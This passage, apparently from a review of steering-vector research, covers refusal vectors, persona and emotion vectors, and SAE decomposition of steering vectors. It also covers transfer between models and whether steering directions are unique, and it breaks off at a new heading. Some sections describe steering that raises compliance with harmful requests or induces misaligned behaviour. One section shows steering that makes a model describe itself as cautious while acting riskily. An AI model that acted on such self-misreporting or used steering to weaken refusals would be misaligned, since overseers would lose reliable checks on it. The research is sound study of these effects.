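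The vector also contains far more numbers than steering requires. Cheng and colleagues set entries to zero, starting with those the output was least sensitive to, and checked how well the rest still steered. They could remove about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and keep most of the effect. Their abstract gives a slightly higher range, 90–99%. At the extreme, a Llama vector with 9 of its 3,072 entries left lost about 5% of its effect on one set of test prompts. Removing the smallest entries first worked less well once more than about 80% of the entries were gone. An entry's size is therefore an imperfect guide to its importance, which depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it.

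### Readable parts of an unreadable vector

Researchers can also examine the term αsW itself. Each head has its own W, so each turns the same steering vector into a different vector, which Cheng and colleagues call a "steering value vector". They applied the logit lens to these vectors and, for comparison, to the original steering vectors.

For one of the optimised vectors in Gemma, the lens applied to the vector itself gave "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet" (Finnish for "sources"), which have nothing to do with refusal. After the vector had passed through the heads that mattered most, the lens gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety" for one head in layer 16, and the beginnings of "wouldn't", "don't" and "isn't" for another in layer 23. A difference-in-means vector in Llama was also unreadable until it had passed through the heads.

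Cheng and colleagues picked these words from each head's top 20, so the full lists are messier. The layer 16 head gave words for "forbidden" with all three kinds of vector, but a head in layer 25 gave words about harm with only two of them. One head in layer 17 gave words about harm only after Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of its output. They suggest that superposition may explain this, because a vector that produces the right concept in some heads may unavoidably produce its opposite in others.

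These results may explain how the vectors Nadaf found could make models perform tasks even though the logit lens showed only incoherent tokens. The lens skips all the later layers, which may give such a vector its recognisable content. Where this happens seems to vary between models. When Nadaf copied activations from one prompt into another at a single layer, Llama models recovered the right answer more often (28–30% on average) than Gemma (10%). Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vectors act at a few particular layers in Llama, while their effect is more spread out in Gemma.

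### Prompts on which steering backfires

Refusal is an easy case. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. One set measures impatience, with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question they computed

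m = (score of the impatient answer) − (score of the patient answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the "steerability". If m rises from −2 to 1 over this range, the slope is 1. A negative slope means that the vector makes the model more patient when it should make it less so.

The average slope often looked fine, but slopes varied widely between questions, and in several sets almost half were negative. The answer format explained part of this variation. Some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was option B than when it was option A, and others showed the reverse. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples so that each letter was the desired answer equally often. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, but it can't make the model equally responsive to the vector in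 both cases.

They also tried the vectors with new instructions in the prompt. The vectors usually still worked, though less well on average, and they carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour the models would not otherwise show. Steering tended to work or fail on the same behaviours in both models, so the failures seemed to come more from the behaviours, or the questions about them, than from either model.

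### Predicting which vectors will work

If training examples give different directions for a behaviour, their average may describe none of the examples well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this idea on 36 of the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat.

If two pairs of texts give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an average of (1, 0), which points in the same direction, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it because most of each difference cancels out. Braun found that behaviours with high average similarity were easier to steer and had fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable behaviours and more than four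 times as long in the least steerable, which indicates much more cancellation in the least steerable ones.

A second predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separated along the steering vector. The two groups barely overlapped for behaviours that steered well, but overlapped heavily for the others. Even then, a trained classifier could often find another direction that separated the groups, so in those cases the activations did differ between the two answers, but mainly along a direction other than the one computed from the averages.

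Better training data did not solve the problem. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. These produced quite different vectors with similar average success, and between 29% and 43% of test questions still moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. Whether a question moved the wrong way depended partly on the prompt format, not only on the question itself.

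Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (squared length of v) / (spread of positive activations + spread of negative activations)

where v is the difference in means and the spread is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activations. In the toy example from the previous section, the positive activations were (3, 1) and (5, 1), the negative ones were (1, 1) and (1, 3), and v was (3, −1). The squared length of v is 10 and each group has a spread of 1, so the ratio is 5. If the positive activations had been (0, 1) and (8, 1), their average and therefore v would be the same, but the ratio would drop to about 0.6. Nothing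 in v itself would reveal the difference.

| Measure of the training activations | Correlation with steerability in the six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Average similarity between individual differences and v | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily the two groups separate in few random dimensions) | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension (how many dimensions the differences occupy) | 0.16 to 0.39 |

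Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for a little under 60% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the layer or the dataset. To see why the two are related, they generated artificial activations with a known concept direction and added other features as noise. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched the true direction, but was almost unrelated to how much the features overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that v points the wrong way. Real models have no known true direction to check against, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor could explain both the ratio and the steerability.

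Both studies measured multiple-choice answers, whereas *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested factual completions, such as which continent a country is in. It also used a different predictor, which was how often the logit lens gives the right answer when applied to the model's ordinary activations at a layer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in the five models tested. For continents, the best accuracy was about 70%, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points in Llama 8B. Steering did almost nothing for whether a number is odd or even, where the lens's accuracy stayed below 5%. The predictor worked only when the concepts were closely matched. Across five more varied types of task, the correlation was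 only 0.18 and not significant.

Billa also trained a small network to extract the answer from the activations before the unembedding. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, this network recovered more than 70% of the answers for all five types of task, while the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect. The activations contained the information, but not in a form that the unembedding could use, and steering worked only in later layers.

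Yet Cheng and colleagues steered refusal at the same layer, layer 15, in the chat version of the model, and one of their vectors could not be read with the lens. Billa also steered refusal from the middle layer of a small Llama model, and points to the clear separation between harmful and harmless requests there. Perhaps later heads convert a refusal vector into a usable form but don't do this for a vector that stands for "Paris". If so, checking whether a vector can be read through the unembedding is a good test for single-word facts but a poor one for behaviours that unfold over a whole answer.

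### Meaning that depends on the rest of the model

The numbers in a steering vector thus do not alone determine what it means. The refusal vector in Gemma had no recognisable content until particular heads had processed it, and a model with different heads could have turned the same numbers into something else. To find out what a vector contributes, a researcher has to look at which layers use it and on which texts.

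The prompt also changes a vector's effect outside multiple-choice tests. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on summaries written by 13 models. Vectors for sentiment, topic and reading level worked well at moderate strengths, but a toxicity vector had almost no effect until it was strong enough to degrade the text, probably because safety training counteracts it. In Llama 3B, the same vector produced much more toxic text at moderate strengths if the prompt also asked for it. The effect was milder for sentiment. Gemma 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift the tone of its summaries by a given amount, but only 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same tone.

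## Whether a steering vector carries the concept it is named after

A steering vector's name is a guess about what separates the two sets of texts used to make it. Researchers can test the guess by checking which new texts activate the vector, whether steering with it produces the trait in new situations, and how it affects related concepts. Vectors for character traits and emotions do well on many of these tests. But some steering vectors mix several concepts, and others change how a model describes itself without changing what it does.

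### Character traits and emotions

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method requires only a plain-language description of the trait. The model produces answers with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. Researchers can add the vector to elicit the trait, subtract it to suppress a trait that finetuning introduced by accident, or measure activations along it to detect when the trait appears.

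*PERSONA* (2026) tested its steering vectors on questions not used to build them. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. The scores rose steadily with steering strength, and negative strengths suppressed the trait. Vectors for opposite traits had strongly negative cosine similarities, as one would expect if the labels fit. Scores for a few traits, such as "dependable", had little room to rise because they were already high without steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) stayed useful across stages of training. It treats them as a summary of how a model represents a trait, not a full account of the mechanism.

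Emotion vectors have been tested in more detail. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers cannot read Claude's activations, so Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the first part of the study on a version of Gemma 2 27B without chat training. Hollowell followed the original design and had Claude write 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. None of the 300 named the emotion, so the vectors had to come from what happens in the stories and how Claude told them.

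For each story, Hollowell averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is then

v = (average over stories about this emotion) − (average over stories about all 171 emotions)

Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common, such as being fiction. A second step removes variation unrelated to emotion. Hollowell collected activations from 500 neutral dialogues and found the directions along which they varied most, keeping enough to account for half of the variation. He then removed each emotion vector's component along those directions. If (0, 1) were the only such direction, the vector (3, −1) would become (3, 0).

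Hollowell then ran 47,274 documents from public collections through Gemma. In his examples for twelve emotions, the passages that activate a vector most strongly are relevant to the emotion, and the vector is mostly inactive on the surrounding text. Within a passage, however, the strongest activation often falls on an uninformative token. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. This doesn't necessarily count against the labels, because earlier work that Hollowell cites found that models gather the sentiment of a passage at neutral tokens such as punctuation. But naming these vectors after their peak tokens would mislabel many of them.

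The vectors also relate to each other roughly as emotions do for people. Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant they are (valence) and how activated they make a person (arousal). In Claude, the two main axes of the emotion vectors had correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 with human ratings of valence and arousal. In Gemma the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67, although Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions. The token embeddings, which represent words before any layer has combined them, already had a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. A good part of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions may therefore come from word choice, while arousal depends more on what the layers compute.

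Unlike Hollowell, Sofroniew and colleagues did steer with their vectors, and found that this influenced Claude's output and could even induce misaligned behaviour. They describe Claude as having "functional emotions", without claiming that it feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to their work, objects that emotions in animals also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and that the vectors change Claude's output without doing this. If that objection is right, "desperation" could still be an accurate name for the concept a vector represents, but steering with the vector wouldn't necessarily put the model into anything like a desperate state.

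### Moving a vector to another model

If two models represent a concept in similar ways, a steering vector from one should work in the other. But the two models' vectors can have different numbers of entries. To convert between them, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, took the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens that both models share and found the matrix A that best maps the first model's vectors onto the second's. They then steered the second model by adding αAv to its activations, where v is the steering vector from the first model and α is a scaling factor.

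Suppose the small model represents each token with two numbers and the large one with three. The token "happy" is (1, 0) in the small model and (0, 2, 0) in the large one, while "table" is (0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). A steering vector of (3, −1) is three times "happy" minus "table", so A maps it to 3 × (0, 2, 0) − (1, 0, 1) = (−1, 6, −1).

Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. They also used transferred vectors to reduce toxic text in GPT-2 models. They conclude that steering vectors transfer between two models whose unembeddings are arranged similarly. The arrangements were usually similar within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but less so within Gemma 2.

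The matrix A comes from tokens alone, with no examples of sycophancy or refusal. It still works for these behaviours, which suggests that models of the same family share much of their internal geometry, including in the middle layers. But this success can't show that a vector's label is right. If a "refusal" vector is really r + f, where r stands for refusal and f for formality, then A(r + f) = Ar + Af, so the formality transfers along with the refusal.

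Transfer also works better for some concepts than others. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that make a model answer in a given language from one model to another. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common ones. Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar method that uses the two models' hidden activations, instead of their tokens, to learn the map between the models.

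Failing to find a vector for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, reports a trait for which the standard procedure could not extract a vector. A persona vector transferred from a finetuned version of the same model recovered the direction.

### Why an ordinary SAE misleads

One way to try to find out what a steering vector contains is to decompose it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They computed the vector from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and passed it through an SAE that Google had trained on that model.

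For comparison, they fed the SAE a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same as for the corrigibility vector. Feature 4888 had a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros, and feature 15603 had a value of about 36 for both. Most of the steering vector's apparent content came from the SAE itself.

The cause is the offset e in the encoder, z = σ(Eh + e). Every ordinary activation contains some components that are there whatever the text is about, and the SAE learns offsets that cancel them. Suppose ordinary activations always score about −80 on some feature. The SAE then learns an offset of +80:

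| Input | Score on the feature | After adding the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −80 | 0 |
| Text that has the property | −65 | 15 |
| Steering vector (difference of the two) | 15 | 95 |
| Vector of zeros | 0 | 80 |

Subtracting one average from another removes the constant −80, but the SAE still adds 80. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore the −80. At ten times the length, the example would give 150 + 80 = 230. Steering vectors therefore lie outside the range of inputs that the SAE learned to handle, even when their length is normal.

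The other problem is that SAEs allow only positive amounts of a feature. This makes sense for an activation, where a feature is either present or absent, but a steering vector can also reduce a feature. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the negative examples. The vector should contain negative amounts of these features, but an SAE sets those amounts to zero.

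A reduction in one feature can also look like an increase in another. For example, the features A = (1, 0) and B = (−0.8, 0.6) point in largely opposite directions. A steering vector that removes two units of A is (−2, 0). Its dot product with A is −2, which the SAE turns into 0, and its dot product with B is 1.6. Ignoring offsets, the SAE's output makes the vector look as if it adds B and has no effect on A. Mayne and colleagues found a real case. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts, while feature 3517, whose direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of 14004, was rarely active on either the positive or the negative prompts. The SAE nevertheless included 3517 in the steering vector's decomposition and gave 14004 a value of zero.

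They suggest running the SAE separately on the positive and negative activations, then subtracting the second set of feature values from the first. The SAE would receive the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences could be negative, but each would include the errors of both decompositions.

### Taking a steering vector apart

Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid these problems with a four-step method, Steering Vector Dissection, which trains a new SAE on differences between activations. They tested it on "medical" and "unsafe" vectors at two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The medical vectors came from comparing questions and answers about biomedical research with general instructions, and the unsafe vectors came from comparing very harmful exchanges with safe ones. The researchers sampled 8,192 exchanges from each set of texts.

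The method first matches each token in a positive text with the token in a batch of negative texts whose activation is closest to its own by cosine similarity. It then subtracts the negative token's activation from the positive token's. An activation reflects both the token and its context, so if the two tokens are similar, subtraction removes most of the token's own contribution and leaves the difference in context.

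They then train a small SAE on these differences. It has 16 features, compared with about 16,000 in the Gemma SAE described earlier, and four of them are active for a typical input. The decoder has no offset, so it rebuilds each difference only by adding together amounts of its 16 directions. The amounts still can't be negative, but since the SAE learns from differences, a direction can stand for a reduction in something.

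To name the directions, they steer the model with each one on ten general instructions and ask GPT-5.4 to describe how the answers changed. The names therefore describe what the directions do to the output rather than which texts activate them. They then filter the directions using other models as judges, which check that each name is relevant to the positive texts and score from 0 to 2 how well it matches the effect of steering on 128 new instructions. Directions that average above 1 go to a vote, in which the judges drop duplicates.

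Between two and seven directions survived in each of the eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. The medical vector contained separate directions for cell signalling, treatments, diseases and research findings. One direction in Llama simply made the model use the word "patients" often. The unsafe vector split into directions for topics such as hacking, explosives and disinformation.

To compare these parts with the original vectors, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered answers to another 128 instructions, had a judge name the main concept that steering had added to each answer, and measured how similar the named concepts were across instructions. The original medical vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.21, and their parts averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. In three of the four cases, the original unsafe vectors scored between 0.16 and 0.24, and their parts averaged between 0.29 and 0.55. In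 the fourth case, an early layer of Qwen, the original vector scored 0.50 and its parts averaged 0.44, because this "unsafe" vector mainly made the model write about cyberattacks, a clear concept but a much narrower one than its name suggests.

In every model and layer, the method also found directions in the unsafe vector that don't fit its label, because they made the model refuse, call the request illegal or leave out the details. In three of the four cases, compliance with harmful requests stayed the same or fell when the researchers added the original vector. Removing a refusal direction from the vector raised compliance at the earlier layer of both models but changed it little at the later one. The unsafe vector plausibly contains refusal directions because, as with Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector, the two sets of texts differ both in how dangerous they are and in how likely the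 model is to refuse, and the vector reflects both differences.

Model judges produced all the names, the scores and the concepts behind the similarity figures. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to compare these with and did not report how often the judges agreed. Filtering also accounts for part of the improvement, because single differences chosen at random became more consistent after the same filter, though usually less so than the SAE's directions.

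The parts also depend on the method used to find them. When the researchers replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, the similarity scores were about as high but the concepts were different. In the later layer of Llama, the SAE split the unsafe vector into disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives. Singular value decomposition found only one usable direction, which made the model write the word "online". The evidence that these vectors are mixtures is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of parts.

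### Testing vectors against a theory of human values

A concept is partly defined by its relations to other concepts. Someone who values achievement is likely to value power as well, and somewhat less likely to put equality first. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle on this basis, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used the circle to test steering vectors for 20 values. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts that

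similarity of two vectors = cos(18° × number of steps between the values)

This gives a predicted cosine similarity of 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. For each value, they used 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one neutral answer. They computed the 20 vectors with several methods, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and compared the cosine similarity of every pair with the prediction. The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, where 1 means the pairs came out in exactly the predicted order.

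| Method | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Directions built from SAE features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Spherical steering | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moving the activation in many small steps (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Vectors optimised on the model's output (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The vectors computed from differences between activations partly reproduced the circle. The optimised vectors did not, although they made the model choose answers expressing the target value about as often as the other vectors did. Abootorabi and colleagues think that optimisation finds shortcuts that produce those answers without representing the value.

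The geometry alone doesn't prove this, since vectors can point in different directions and still have much the same effect, as Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors did. A second test is more convincing because it uses the model's answers. Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards one value and measured how its answers changed on questions about each of the other 19. After they adjusted for values that were generally easy to move, vectors based on activation differences tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken conflicting ones. The optimised vectors showed almost no such pattern, so an optimised "achievement" vector seems to represent something narrower than what people mean by achievement.

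A correlation of 0.51 is far from a perfect match, and some of it may come from overlap between the example texts. Many arguments express several values at once, which might make the vectors for related values look alike. When the researchers favoured examples that express a single value, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained. It also remained when they reworded all the examples, and when they used a different theory, which divides six moral foundations into two groups.

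Within a model family, the match to the circle usually improved with size, but a strong model doesn't necessarily match it closely. With the difference in means, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B at 0.41. Chat training weakened the match for every method, which matters because people usually want to steer chat models.

### Self-description and behaviour

Researchers test even the well-supported persona vectors mostly by having a judge rate a model's text. These ratings may not show how the model acts, since it could write like a reckless person while still making cautious choices. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found something like this in strategic games, where steering could affect a model's rhetoric and its strategy differently.

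Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the gap directly. They steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured both what the models chose and how they described themselves. The models made choices in two psychology tasks. In one, a player turns over cards for points but loses points for hitting a bad card. In the other, a player pumps up a balloon that may burst. The models described themselves by answering a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take specific risks.

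They built "risk-taking" vectors in nine ways, one of which followed the persona vector recipe. The nine ways fall into the four groups below. They compared each vector's effect with the effects of random directions of the same length, and the table reports the results in standard deviations of the random effects. They counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average in the right direction.

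| What the vector came from | Typical effect on choices | Typical effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own risky and cautious choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions and personality profiles, including the persona vector, had a real effect on how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but on their choices in none of 40. Stronger steering didn't change this. The models described themselves as risk-takers but kept choosing as before. Vectors made from the models' own choices had a real effect on choices in all 16 tests but little effect on self-description.

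The name "risk-taking" doesn't fit the choice vectors very well either. A vector built from one task kept only about 7% of its effect on the other task, so it seems to represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than a general willingness to take risks.

Only the vectors from task instructions affected both choices and self-description, and the researchers suspected that the wording was responsible. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to prefer large numbers. They therefore computed 12 directions for such cues, including quantities, answer formats and task wording, and removed the vectors' components along them. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of the random directions. The choice vectors kept 74%. This correction may remove too much, since preferring more cards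 is also part of taking a risk in the card task.

Vectors that moved choices were nearly at right angles to vectors that moved self-description. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from one kind of vector everything it shared with the other, it kept between 92% and 102% of its effect. This let them combine a choice vector B with a self-description vector S:

v = (1 − β)B + βS, or v = (1 − β)B − βS

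They scaled the result to a standard length and tried values of β from 0.3 to 0.7. Choices and self-description moved together in 91% of cases with the plus sign, but with the minus sign they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model steered with the minus sign could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, so a questionnaire would be a poor check on its behaviour.

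The experiments covered one trait and single decisions, so they don't show how a steered model would act over a long task. Other traits may also behave differently. A model refuses entirely in text, for instance, which leaves less room for its words and actions to differ. Training may also bring words and actions closer together. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which models finetuned to make risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

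## Whether a steering direction is unique and keeps its meaning when scaled or added

A label such as "honesty" suggests properties that a steering vector may not have. The vector may not be the only one that stands for honesty in the model, since very different vectors can steer a model in the same way. Doubling it may not give more honesty, because a single direction can steer the model towards different things at different lengths. Adding a "formality" vector may not give text that is both honest and formal.

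### Directions that later layers ignore

Suppose an activation has three numbers (x, y, z), and the rest of the model turns it into scores for two tokens. The Jacobian J is the matrix that records how much each score changes when each number is nudged. It has a row for each score and a column for each number. If the first score is simply x and the second is y, then

J = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the scores by Jv. For v = (2, 0, 0), the change is (2, 0). For v = (2, 0, 5), it is also (2, 0), because J multiplies the third number by zero. The two vectors steer this model identically, even though they are 68 degrees apart.

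The vectors that J turns into zero form its null space. Here, these are the vectors of the form (0, 0, z). Adding one to a steering vector doesn't change the scores, but it does matter if a researcher uses the steering vector as a detector. The activation (0, 0, 3) has a dot product of 0 with (2, 0, 0) and 15 with (2, 0, 5), so only the second vector would detect it.

Real models also rescale their activations, so two steering vectors that would otherwise give the same scores can give different ones. Suppose the toy model divides each activation by its length before reading off the scores. The first steering vector changes the activation (1, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and gives scores of (0.6, 0.8). The second changes it to (3, 4, 5), which has length about 7.1 and gives scores of about (0.42, 0.57). The third number still has no score of its own, but it now lowers the other two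 scores by increasing the length.

A very small third number would barely change the scores. With 0.1 in place of 5, they would fall by only 0.02%. The Jacobian of the rescaled model at the activation (1, 4, 0) therefore still has (0, 0, 1) in its null space. But a Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes, and steering vectors are often larger than that.

### The argument that steering vectors are not unique

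Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use null spaces to argue that a vector's effects can never single it out. They call two steering vectors v and v′ equivalent if

F(h + αv) = F(h + αv′)

for every prompt and every strength α, where h is the activation and F stands for all the later layers. Their main proposition is that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions. The proof replaces F with a linear approximation:

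steered scores ≈ unsteered scores + αJv

If n is in the null space, then J(v + βn) = Jv for any number β, and each β gives another equivalent vector.

The proposition states an equivalence, which requires exactly equal outputs on all prompts and at all strengths, but the proof shows only roughly equal outputs on one prompt at small strengths. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the error grows with the square of the strength α, but argue from their experiments that it is negligible in practice.

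A language model may not have a null space at all. The toy model has three numbers and only two scores, so some direction must have no effect on the scores. In the paper's own example of a language model, an activation has about 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are enough scores for every direction to affect at least one. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that networks respond mainly to a small number of directions. That is plausible, but a weak response can still become large when the vector is scaled up. If the toy model passed on 1% of the third number, adding 5 to it would change a score by only 0.05, but adding 500 would change it by 5.

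The Jacobian also depends on the prompt. If later layers ignore the third number on one prompt and the second number on another, they ignore no direction on both, and testing both prompts would distinguish (2, 0, 0) from (2, 0, 5). Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that extra prompts don't help when all of them share a null space. Their example assumes, without showing, that every prompt measures the same 139 of a Qwen model's 2,048 dimensions.

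The figure of 139 and a similar one for a Llama model, 57 out of 4,096, come from how activations varied over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. An activation value that stays constant on ordinary text can still have a large effect when somebody changes it. And if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, however many the model uses.

The second argument is that a model's coordinates are arbitrary. As with rotating the residual stream, multiplying every activation by a matrix A doesn't change the model's behaviour if the next layer's weights undo it. If v was a steering vector in the old model, Av has the same effect in the new one. This is true, but it involves changing the model, and a researcher who computed a difference in means in the new model would get Av automatically. The argument therefore doesn't show whether a given model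 has one "honesty" direction or many.

### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email paired with a request for a casual text message. They then added a random vector n at right angles to v and compared the text the model wrote when steered with v and with v + n. They used simple word-based rules to score how strongly each text showed the trait.

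An earlier version of the paper covers formality, politeness and humour, and the latest covers five traits, including sentiment and truthfulness. Both versions report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. The average d was 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama in the earlier version, and 0.119 and 0.131 in the latest. In another comparison, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave similar scores.

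How strongly these numbers count as support depends on how long n is compared with v. In the latest version, n has a length of 1. If v has a length of 10, adding n turns it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect little change in the text. If v also has a length of 1, adding n turns it by 45 degrees, and the result is far more informative. In the earlier version, n was scaled so that v + n would be about as long as v. Adding a vector at right angles always makes the total longer, so this is possible only if n is short compared with v.

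The earlier version also reports that when random vectors n replaced the extracted vectors v altogether, they were between 96% and 102% as effective. A small n can't explain this, and neither can the null space, because a vector that later layers ignore should have no effect on its own.

The simplest explanation is that v also did very little. Suppose the unsteered model scores 0.88 for formality, v raises this to 0.89 and n leaves it at 0.88. The random vector then appears 99% as effective as v, although neither has steered the model much. If the unsteered score were 0.40 and v raised it to 0.90, a random vector that did nothing would appear only 44% as effective. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence unless both vectors clearly move the model away from its unsteered behaviour. The same doubt applies to the pair with a cosine similarity of −0.54. Those vectors point in largely opposite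 directions, so it would be remarkable if both made text more formal, but they may both have left it unchanged.

Other results in the earlier version also fit poorly with equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected equivalent vectors to produce highly correlated scores across prompts, but the average correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.41. In a further test with medical and legal topics, emails and tweets, and prompts about safety, all 24 values of d were above 0.2, and the largest was 0.63.

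A test on raw token scores gives some idea of how strong the vectors were. It compares two distances, using a random vector n at right angles to v and another random vector r, both as long as v:

R = (distance between scores under v and under v + n) / (distance between scores under v and under r)

R was below 1 in every case, which Venkatesh and Kurapath take as evidence of equivalence. But R would be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction, because v + n is closer to v than r typically is. If v has length 1, v + n is 1 away from it, while r is typically about 1.4 away.

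More generally, let a be the size of v's effect on the scores and s the size of a random vector's effect. If the model is roughly linear and the effects are at right angles to each other, then

R = s / √(a² + s²)

A steering vector five times as strong as a random one would give R ≈ 0.2. Solving for a/s gives the last column of the table.

| Model and trait | R | Implied effect of v, relative to a random vector |
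|---|---|---|
| Qwen, humour | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, formality | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Llama, humour | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Llama, formality | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Llama, politeness | 0.65 | 1.2 |

On this estimate, the Qwen vectors moved the token scores slightly less than random vectors of the same length did for formality and politeness, and only half as much for humour. They could still have steered the model if their effects all pushed towards the trait while the random effects cancelled out. Venkatesh and Kurapath make this argument, comparing v to a steady wind and n to turbulence. It could explain why adding n makes little difference to the text, but if the argument is right, n alone should not work as well as v.

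Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors are better evidence that steering vectors aren't unique, because each one actually changed whether the model refused. The cosine similarities between them were as low as 0.10.

### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

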